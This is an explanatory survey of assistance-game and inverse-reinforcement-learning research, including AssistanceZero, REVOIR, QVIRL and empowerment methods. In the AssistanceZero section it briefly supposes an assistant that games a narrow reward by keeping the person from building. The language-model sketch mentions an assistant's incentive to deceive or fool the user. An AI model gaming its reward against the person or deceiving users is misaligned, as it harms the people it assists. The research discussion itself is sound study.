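In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed the coordinator's huge set of actions. Their method works backwards from the last step, so at each point it already has the assistant's planned response to everything the person might do next. Because the person knows her θ, the planner can take each θ in turn, find which of her actions leads to the best result, and write it into the table. With ten utilities and five actions, the planner evaluates 50 combinations for each of the assistant's plans, whereas the earlier method had to try all 5¹⁰ tables, nearly ten million.

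They proved that this change to the Bellman update, the basic step of such backward calculations, never discards the best plan. It cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. It also works when the person is imperfect, provided her choices depend on how good each action is, as under Boltzmann rationality.

They tested it on cooking tasks with two ingredients and a varying number of recipes:

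| Possible recipes | Standard exact method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The standard method had not finished after two hours with three ingredients, while the new method took five seconds. Adding the same idea to an approximate method, which simulates possible futures at random, allowed it to handle six and seven ingredients. One of the solved tasks had about 10¹⁰ states.

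The saving applied to the person's decision rules, but the number of possible plans for the assistant still multiplies with every step it looks ahead. Malik and colleagues said they were far from handling the high-dimensional, continuous real world. Eight years later, Lazarski and Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe this kind of planning as too slow for a robot to do while it works. Practical systems such as AssistanceZero have performed well, but without a proof that they play close to optimally.

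### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

In July 2026, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave guarantees of this kind in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, for a version of the game with many short rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

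A policy for the person is a table that gives an action for each preference, and a policy for the assistant is a table that gives a response to each of her actions. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A responses, the number of pairs of tables is

M_H^N × M_A^(M_H)

Suppose a human has one of ten possible preferences and chooses one of five actions, and a robot sees that action and then chooses one of five actions itself. There are 5¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁰, possible pairs of deterministic human and robot policies. With twenty possible preferences, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷.

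The measure of success is assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of tables) − (total reward actually earned)

The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over all the rounds. The players aim for a share α of its reward. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, their average reward eventually exceeds or comes arbitrarily close to α times the best pair's average.

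Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The algorithms need to search only for the assistant's table, because once the person knows how the assistant will respond to each action, she can pick the action that best suits her current preference. The more useful responses the table already contains, the less another one adds. This property, called submodularity, makes it possible to find a fairly good table without examining every possible one.

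Suppose someone orders lunch by pressing one of two buttons, and an assistant decides which dish each button orders. The person has one of six equally common preferences each day. Dish A suits preferences 1, 2 and 3, dish B suits 4, 5 and 6, and dish C suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the assistant chooses one dish at a time, it starts with C, which suits the most preferences. Adding A or B then covers only one more preference, so lunch is right on five days out of six. Assigning A and B to the buttons would make lunch right every day. When a person's actions serve only as signals, as these buttons do, choosing the most useful addition at each step always achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, and here it achieves 83%.

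The two players must also arrive at matching tables without anyone setting both. In the solution, the person follows a learning algorithm that seldom changes her table, and the assistant records which responses have worked well for each of her actions. Regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her spell out a whole new table for the assistant through a string of actions, regret grows roughly as √T, which is the slowest rate possible apart from logarithmic factors. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code, and about 100 times as many with it.

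### Why 63% is the limit

The same researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never returns "yes" wrongly and returns "yes" with reasonable probability when that is the correct answer. Few complexity theorists expect RP to equal NP.

Their proof uses a generalised version of the lunch problem. The person has *k* buttons, the assistant has many dishes, and each dish suits some set of preferences. At most *k* dishes can be in use, so finding the best pair of tables means choosing *k* sets that together cover as many preferences as possible. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where some *k* sets cover everything from cases where no *k* sets cover much more than 63%. A learning algorithm with a better guarantee could tell these cases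 apart, because its reward would be noticeably higher when full coverage was possible.

This proof, unlike the one by Fern and colleagues, assumes the person is fully cooperative. The difficulty comes from her having too few signals to express everything she might want, not from her hiding anything. If she had a separate button for each preference, the lunch problem would be trivial.

A limit of this kind applies to guarantees that cover every game. An assistant may get more than 63% in the games people actually play, as even a simple method can in the button example. Lusena and colleagues make the same point about POMDPs, for which existing algorithms are often both fast and nearly optimal. But designers have no assurance that a fast algorithm will do well on a game nobody has tested.

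The percentage of the maximum reward that an assistant earns depends on where the scale puts zero, so 63% of the reward does not mean 63% of what people care about. If every outcome is worth at least 0.5 on the scale, even the worst assistant earns at least half of the maximum. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would not change anyone's preferences, but the same assistant might then earn nothing.

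The positive result also depends on conditions that may not hold for a real assistant. The assistant sees the reward after each round, whereas in the original game it has to infer how satisfied the person is. The person has to follow a specified learning algorithm. Each round is a single exchange, so the problem remains open for long tasks with one fixed preference, which are the usual case in assistance games.

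The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round if the sequence is fixed before play begins, but it fails if preferences can react to what the players have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a game in which the assistant has to name the person's preference, and the person has one signal fewer than there are preferences. An adversary who knows the history of play picks each new preference. Given that history, the two players randomise independently, so the adversary can always find a preference that they will communicate correctly with a probability of at most one half. The players are therefore right at most half the time on average, whereas with ten preferences the best fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have been right at least 90% of the time. More rounds of play do not close this gap. Real preferences seldom change to frustrate an assistant, so this too is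 a worst case, but it rules out a general guarantee for people whose wants respond to the help they get.

### When the person acts to be understood

The person can make the robot's work easier by teaching it, as in the paperclip example. Researchers call a person who does this pedagogic, and call a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions on that basis. In one solution that Malik and colleagues computed, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time if she were alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have started with tomatoes if she wanted soup. Taking bread or meat would be less clear because either could go with both meals.

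Working out such behaviour can lead to an endless regress, because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on how the robot expects her to choose. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) ends the regress by looking for a pair of strategies in which her choices are sensible given how the robot interprets them, and its interpretation is correct given how she chooses. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and a Boltzmann-rational person (β = 5), a person and robot using such strategies cooked the right meal 97% of the time. They did so 46% of the time when the person acted as if alone and the robot interpreted her actions on that assumption. With a much more erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

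More than one pair of strategies may match. If pressing a blue button can mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", either convention works as long as both players use it. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people tend to settle on the more obvious one. They also acknowledge that finding matching strategies is still, in general, as hard as solving a POMDP.

Lazarski and Fisac showed in July 2026 that for some games a short chain of reasoning is enough. They number its levels, with H for the human and R for the robot:

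- H0 pursues her goal as if she were alone.
- R1 assumes that she is H0 and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
- H2 anticipates how R1 would react to each of her possible actions.
- R3 assumes that she is H2, and is the robot that actually acts.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add the third and the robot the last. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The robot initially assigns probability *b* to the person wanting the wide shape.

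Suppose she does want it, and puts her block at the side. An H0 who wanted the wide shape would always do this, but an H0 who wanted the tall shape could start with either block and would do it half the time. R1's belief in the wide shape therefore becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If *b* is 0.25, this is 0.40. R1 puts the last block at the side only if the value is above 0.5, so it puts the block on top and completes the tall shape. Putting her block on top would only have convinced R1 that she wanted the tall one. Whenever *b* is below one third, nothing she can do will get her the wide shape. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake.

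If she instead reasons as H2, she imagines an R1 that tends to choose the better action but sometimes slips, following the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. When she wants the tall shape, a block at the side earns the pair 1.20 points on average and a block on top earns 1.76, because a block on top makes R1 certain of what she wants. She therefore always chooses the top, no longer picking between the two at random. When she wants the wide shape, the side is still better, at 0.80 points against −0.24. Since she now places a block at the side only when she wants the wide shape, R3 becomes certain of her goal when it sees one there, whatever it believed before, and finishes the shape correctly.

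The woman who wants the wide shape has put her block in the same place as before. Her action is now more informative because people who want the tall shape no longer put their blocks there.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, however long, if the game is "action-separable". H2's best actions for each goal must differ from her best actions for every other goal. Signalling the goal must also not reduce the pair's reward below what it would have been if the robot had known the goal all along. Their algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With ten goals, ten human actions and five robot actions, that is 500 combinations.

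Many games fall outside this class, which requires at least as many human actions as goals. The hard versions of the lunch problem have fewer actions than goals. The paperclip game falls outside the class for two reasons. The person has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and she gives up 0.02 of reward to make her preference clear. Lazarski and Fisac leave open what happens when one action is best for several goals and so only partly reveals which goal the person has.

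R3's certainty also depends on a perfectly rational H2. If she instead follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, a block at the side raises R3's belief from 0.25 to 0.55, which is still just enough. But if she also imagines an R1 that rarely makes mistakes, with β = 10, she expects R1 to finish the tall shape almost regardless of what she does. Her two placements then differ in value by less than 0.04 points, whichever shape she wants, and R3's belief rises only to 0.26. The method works well only when people choose much as H2 would, and real people may not be thinking about what the robot will learn from them.

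## Learned assistants and the question of explicit uncertainty

The hardness results concern the worst case, so an assistant might still do well by learning an approximate strategy from many simulated games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, reached superhuman strength this way in games that are also too large to solve exactly. Until recently, the approach was hard to apply to assistance games. Earlier studies used games with fewer than 20 possible goals, and the block-stacking example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has two. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

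### Building a house the assistant cannot see

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both can move, place blocks and break them, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. The person sees a plan of the house she has to build, but the assistant sees only the grid and what she does.

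Here θ is the finished house. A correct placement or removal earns the pair one point, and a wrong one loses them a point. The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some of the houses aside for testing. The assistant needs to know little about θ to dig out a foundation that the person has outlined, but a lot to add decorations.

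The researchers first fixed a human model to play the person's part, which turns the game into a POMDP. They then tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that plays many games and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. If a placement is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is

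p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. An untrained assistant's placements are nearly always wrong, so the clearest lesson of its early games is to leave the blocks alone. The person's own successes and mistakes also count towards the shared reward, which makes the effect of the assistant's actions harder to detect.

The best PPO variant built about 7% of the house, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to reward the assistant only for its own blocks to achieve this. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

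### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. Like AlphaZero, it searches through possible continuations of the game. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules of chess and who has won. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on θ, so the program has to predict both. Its neural network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

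- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The search builds a tree of imagined futures, one simulation at a time:

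1. Starting from the present, the program picks the assistant action with the highest score.
2. It draws a human action at random from the human-action head's probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, where the value head estimates the rest.
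5. It uses the total to update the average result of every action along the path.

The score in the first step is

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of action *a* so far, π(a) is its probability under the policy head, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point, and *c* is a constant. An action that looks promising but has few tries gets a bonus, which shrinks as the search tries it more. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in play, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

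Training then moves the policy head towards the search's choices, the value head towards the rewards that followed, the human-action head towards what the simulated person did, and the goal head towards the true house. A further loss term keeps the goal head from drifting towards the houses it has seen most recently.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training:

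| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

"Human actions" counts the blocks that the simulated person placed or broke. Without memory, the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, the assistant contributed nothing, as one would expect in a game where evidence about θ arrives gradually.

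### Choosing a simulated person

All of this depends on the human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were reward-based models, trained with reinforcement learning to build a known house as efficiently as they could, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three were imitation models, networks trained on recordings to predict people's next actions. The last three combined the approaches by searching for high-reward actions while staying close to an imitation model.

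The recordings covered 18 games by five people. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half, an experienced player assisted without seeing the plan. The table shows the two reward-based models and, for the other two kinds, the versions trained on all 18 games. Prediction error is higher when a model assigned lower probability to the actions people took when building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built alone in 10 minutes |
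|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model best predicted single actions, but its small errors accumulated over a long game and left it well behind real builders. The combined model was nearly as accurate and worked at close to human speed. When the researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others, the combined models generally produced the best assistants and the reward-based ones the worst.

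### Sixteen people and a blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model to train the assistant that they tested on real people. Sixteen participants each built one house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the human expert 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant 1.7. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed several participants. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

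The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 probably overstates the advantage over today's training methods. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from, in addition to 10,000 simulated games of people building. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because a single move in Minecraft is hard to judge by itself.

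The game also removed several difficulties that a general assistant would face. Any arrangement of blocks was a possible goal, so the right θ was always among the hypotheses, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. During training, the program could calculate the true reward after every move because it had access to the goal house, which was hidden from the assistant. Each game had one goal, which the participants could see as a transparent blueprint. A general assistant would have no comparable collection of human utilities to train on, and people have no similar specification of what they want from life.

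### Explicit probabilities over many goals

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games describe well what people should want from a machine, but he doesn't work on them. They rely on explicit probability distributions over utilities that depend on many variables, and he thinks nobody has good techniques for this. He expects very capable AI to arrive before such techniques do. Lawrence Chan, who was a doctoral student at CHAI when he commented on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, took the same view. The only exception he mentioned, not seriously, was asking a language model how uncertain it is.

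AssistanceZero has an explicit distribution over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. This is manageable because the goal head treats each location separately, so it needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. These probabilities don't capture how the locations depend on each other. Suppose a house is equally likely to be all oak or all stone. The goal head gives oak and stone 50% each at every location, as it would for a random mixture. Once the person places a stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone everywhere, so it can still learn that the blocks match.

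The omission does no harm here because the reward is a sum over locations, so the expected points for one block depend only on that block's probability. But many utilities don't add up like this. If the person valued only a matching pair of blocks, the goal head's probabilities would imply a 25% chance of being right for both a mixed pair and a pair of oak blocks, when the true chances are zero for the mixed pair and 50% for the oak pair.

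*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces QVIRL, a method that keeps track of some of these dependencies. QVIRL is a form of Bayesian IRL, which infers a distribution over rewards from demonstrations. Earlier Bayesian IRL methods either worked only on very small problems or lost much of the uncertainty. A major obstacle is having to solve a planning problem for each possible reward function.

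QVIRL avoids this by learning a distribution over Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. Boltzmann rationality turns Q-values directly into probabilities of actions, and one step of arithmetic recovers the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The method approximates the distribution with a bell curve for each Q-value and estimates how the Q-values vary together.

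Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 grid worlds small enough to allow comparison with a slow method that samples from the true distribution. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for the closest earlier method. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100, policies based on QVIRL's average estimate scored 71, and the slow method scored 75. QVIRL also learned from the raw pixels of two Atari games, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before, and played about as well as a leading method that keeps no distribution over rewards.

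This is real progress on the problem Shah and Chan raised, but the researchers confirmed the accuracy of the probabilities only in the grid worlds, where they could compare them with the slow method's. Even there, QVIRL was less reliable about unlikely rewards. When the researchers chose policies to do well in the worst 10% of cases, QVIRL's policies scored 50 in those cases and the slow method's scored 62. A cautious assistant needs to get such cases right. The demonstrators in these tests were programs that followed the Boltzmann rule QVIRL assumes, and they acted alone, with no assistant to teach.

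### Beliefs written in plain language

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how one could train a language model in an assistance game. The actions would be messages, the state would be the conversation so far, and the reward parameters would be text descriptions of tasks that people might want done. One language model would play a person with such a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward at the end of the conversation would depend on a task it couldn't see. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would be given the task and fooling the simulated person would earn no reward.

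The simulated user is a weak point because language models normally learn to behave like assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained on real conversations to write the user's side, given a summary of what the user wants. A general summary produced more useful simulated users than a fully detailed summary or no summary.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a conversational assistance game much like the one in the sketch, but without training the assistant. Their system, REVOIR, does almost what Chan joked about. A language model proposes a few possible intentions in plain words and scores how well each fits the conversation, and REVOIR uses these scores as the weights of an explicit belief. It then decides whether to ask a question using the same calculation as in the food-ordering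 example, with a language model simulating the user's answers and supplying every number.

REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The best version of REVOIR updated its beliefs about each part of an intention independently, the same kind of simplification that AssistanceZero makes with its blocks.

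When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked for less clarification in total, while the other methods in that comparison asked for more. REVOIR asked for less because it often learned as much from acting and being corrected as it would have from asking a question.

A belief made of a handful of sentences covers very little of the space of possible intentions. One advantage over a fixed prior is that the language model can propose a new intention partway through a conversation, even one that previously had no probability. But the scores are not guaranteed to behave like probabilities, and the users in these experiments were also language models.

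### What training selects

Shah has another objection that would remain even if the probabilities were good. Modern AI comes from training large networks, which amounts to searching for a program that performs well on the training examples. Many programs do equally well. Some may keep track of what people could want and use evidence to narrow down the possibilities, while others may follow rules that happen to give the same results. Training controls only behaviour on the examples, so it doesn't ensure that the program reasons like an assistant in an assistance game. Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

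Without search, AssistanceZero chooses its moves from the policy head alone, and it does as well as it does with search. The goal head's probabilities shaped the policy during training, but the finished assistant can act without calculating them. The network may represent its uncertainty internally, or it may have learned good responses to common building patterns. Its success on new houses from the same collection is compatible with both.

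The same question arises for language models. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model, Qwen3-8B, ask a simulated user about them. Training rewarded the model for the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. With one question allowed per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of them and the untrained model 28%. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 14% and 15%, so training had improved the model's questions, not its guesses.

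The improvement also held with human users. In a study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce a picture by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, versus 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished sooner. The trained model's questions were about 20 words longer, but answering them moved the final description about twice as far toward the target.

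An assistant that was uncertain about the user's goal ought to behave this way, but the model keeps no explicit belief about that goal. It might be working out what this user probably wants, or it might have learned which details descriptions of photographs usually contain. When the model could choose how many questions to ask, it tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Pranav M R and colleagues note that people's preferences are often uncertain or still developing, but the participants, like the builders in Minecraft, had a fixed target in front of them.

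Changing the situation is one way to tell such programs apart. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained models to choose between guessing what a user meant, answering several interpretations at once, and asking, given numerical penalties for these choices. The models also responded sensibly to penalties that had not appeared in training. This suggests that they had not just memorised a habit of always or never asking, though it shows little about how they represent the user's goal. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, propose a more direct test, in which a model must identify what a speaker is referring to. They compare the model's uncertainty when it only has to answer with its uncertainty when it asks for clarification.

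General reasoning ability alone doesn't seem to produce the missing behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, reason for longer before answering ambiguous questions. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. It apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to one interpretation of the question.

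REVOIR partly avoids Shah's objection because its belief and its rule for asking questions are written outside the network, where people can read them. But a trained network still generates the possible intentions, predicts the user's answers and estimates how good each outcome would be. If the network leaves out what the user wants, or rates a bad outcome highly, REVOIR will act on that mistake even when it follows its explicit rule correctly.

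### Helping without inferring a utility

Another response is to stop inferring the person's utility. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions influence what happens later. Formally, it is the mutual information between her current action and future states, or how much one learns about the future by observing what she does now. If she can press either of two buttons with equal probability and both lead to the same room, her empowerment is zero. If the assistant unlocks a door so that each button leads to a different room, her empowerment rises to one bit. The assistant can do this without knowing which room she prefers.

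Myers and colleagues also prove a connection with reward. Under certain assumptions, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (the person's average reward)

so high empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward. The person must be Boltzmann-rational with rationality β, and must be able to reach every state eventually. Her reward function must also come from a distribution that is uniform over states, so that she is no more likely to care about one state than another. The method needs no prior over utilities to run, but this guarantee depends on a very particular one.

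On all three kitchen layouts they tried in the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant did better than one that inferred rewards. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, against 39 for reward inference and 69 for an assistant that acted at random. In these tests, a program that imitated human players took the place of the person.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which often suggest long blocks of code that start well and then go wrong. When the next piece of a program is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant might as well write it for her. The researchers therefore trained their assistant to continue a program only while a language model gave the whole continuation a probability above a set threshold. They used a threshold of 1 in 16 with real programmers.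 If each fragment of code has a probability of 90%, the continuation can run to 26 fragments, but a single fragment with a probability of 5% ends it, and the programmer makes that decision herself.

Eighteen programmers tried the empowering assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78% said they would prefer to use the empowering one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. All the tasks were short competition problems, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger software projects.

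The method still uses explicit probabilities, but they concern the next piece of text, which is much easier to check than a utility. However, it cannot make choices on someone's behalf. In the food-ordering example, an empowering assistant would keep both cake and fruit available, which is little help to someone who wants lunch ordered while she is in a meeting. People also sometimes want fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child greatly reduces a family's choice of holidays, and that an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason.

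## Why behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants

An assistant may have the right utility function among its hypotheses, and enough computing power to use it, and still be unable to identify it. Bayes' rule separates hypotheses only when they predict different behaviour, and people with very different wants can behave in exactly the same way. Some ambiguity remains even if the person is perfectly rational, and far more remains if nobody knows how rational she is.

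### A perfectly rational person

Suppose the assistant knows that a person always takes the best action for her reward function. Doubling every reward would leave her best actions unchanged, so the assistant cannot infer the scale of her rewards from her behaviour. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice depends only on β multiplied by the reward. Someone with β = 2 who values cake at 1 therefore behaves just like someone with β = 1 who values it at 2.

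In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) regard ambiguity in the scale of a reward function as harmless, because rescaling doesn't change how the person ranks outcomes. This is true of any single reward function, but an assistant that averages over several hypotheses needs to put them on a common scale. Otherwise, a hypothesis with rewards ten times as large will count ten times as much.

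A less obvious ambiguity concerns when the rewards arrive. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula. Choose any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward *r* with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor and E[h(s′)] is the average of *h* over the states that action *a* may lead to. This is called potential shaping. A person who moves to a state with a high *h* receives an advance, which she pays back on leaving. Over a whole plan, these payments cancel out except for *h* at the starting state, and that is the same for every plan. The best plan is therefore still the best.

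For example, a woman is either at home or in the park, and each hour she stays where she is or walks to the other place. Let γ be 0.9. Perhaps each hour in the park is worth 1 to her and each hour at home 0. Setting *h* to 0 at home and 10 in the park gives another explanation:

| What she does | If she likes being in the park | If she likes walking there |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
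| Walks to the park | 0 | 9 |
| Stays in the park | 1 | 0 |
| Walks home | 1 | −9 |

In the right-hand column, the park itself has no value to her. She enjoys the walk there and dislikes the walk back. Under both explanations, her best plan is to walk to the park and stay, and setting out now is 0.9 points better than waiting an hour. Her random mistakes would also follow the same pattern, because the gap in value between any two actions is the same.

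The reward function consists of four numbers, but her behaviour gives only two frequencies from which to infer them: how often she sets out from home and how often she leaves the park. More data would improve the estimates of these frequencies but would not add a third. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is also undetermined in situations the person never reaches.

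### When the environment changes

As long as the park and the path stay as they are, it doesn't matter which explanation the assistant believes, since it will recommend the same behaviour either way. But people want assistants because they make new things possible. Suppose roadworks divert the path back to the woman's front door, and a car will now take her to the park if she waits at home. If she likes being in the park, she should wait for the car. An assistant that believes the other explanation will send her round the path for ever, because under that explanation she gains 9 points a lap.

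This error depends on how the assistant records the reward. The formula averages over where an action used to lead, so it assigns the 9 points to setting out. Rawat and Rust note that the original 1999 definition of shaping applies to each move from one state to the next. If the assistant had assigned the points to arriving in the park, a lap would earn nothing, and the car would be the best choice under both explanations.

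Knowing what kind of thing the person cares about also helps determine her reward. If it depends only on where she is, she cannot be walking for its own sake, and her behaviour in this example determines the reward up to an added constant. Rawat and Rust describe a test that shows why this matters, using a simulated four-legged ant. A program that had learned to imitate the ant's walk failed completely when the researchers disabled two of the legs. A method that separated the reward from the shaping allowed the ant to develop a new, crawling gait.

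Another remedy is to observe the same person in several environments. Observing the woman once after the roadworks would show whether she waits for the car. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine a reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environment to see next. Their method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about what is still uncertain. They prove that after *n* rounds, the loss from acting on the learned reward is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, even in the worst of the available environments, however many there are. In their tests,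 the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn equally transferable rewards.

This suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time. But few people would let an assistant rearrange their lives to make their behaviour easier to interpret. The guarantee also assumes that the expert acts optimally apart from random variation of a known size. For experts who don't, Villin and colleagues add an error proportional to how far the expert falls short.

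### Wants and beliefs

Rational people act on their beliefs, which may be false. Suppose a woman takes a longer way home to avoid a dog, and would give up at most 2 points of reward to avoid it. She might think there is a 1% chance of a bite that would be 200 points bad for her, or a 10% chance of a bite that would be 20 points bad. From her behaviour, the assistant can learn only the product of the probability and the harm, which is 2 points in both cases. If the assistant knows that the real chance is 5%, it also needs to know how bad a bite would be for her. With a harm of 200 points, the expected loss on the short route is 10 points, so she should keep taking the detour. With a harm of 20, the expected loss is 1 point, so she should take the short route if the detour loses her more than that.

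*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the same problem for AI systems. An agent's behaviour only partly determines its model of the world, so an observer can at best work out a set of actions the agent might take in new conditions.

Economists have worked on separating wants from beliefs since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. They study series of decisions with later consequences, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust show that this field and IRL have arrived at nearly the same equations, including the Boltzmann formula. Both need assumptions from outside the data to recover a reward.

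A common assumption is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Under this assumption, the woman's estimate for the dog would be 5%, and her detour would show that a bite is 40 points bad. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly make the same assumption.

Economists also often assume that they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. In a study of people reading serial fiction, the anchor was giving up the story, with a reward of zero. Economists can then work out the rewards of all other actions from how often people choose them. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong, and its predictions about new conditions may be wrong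 too.

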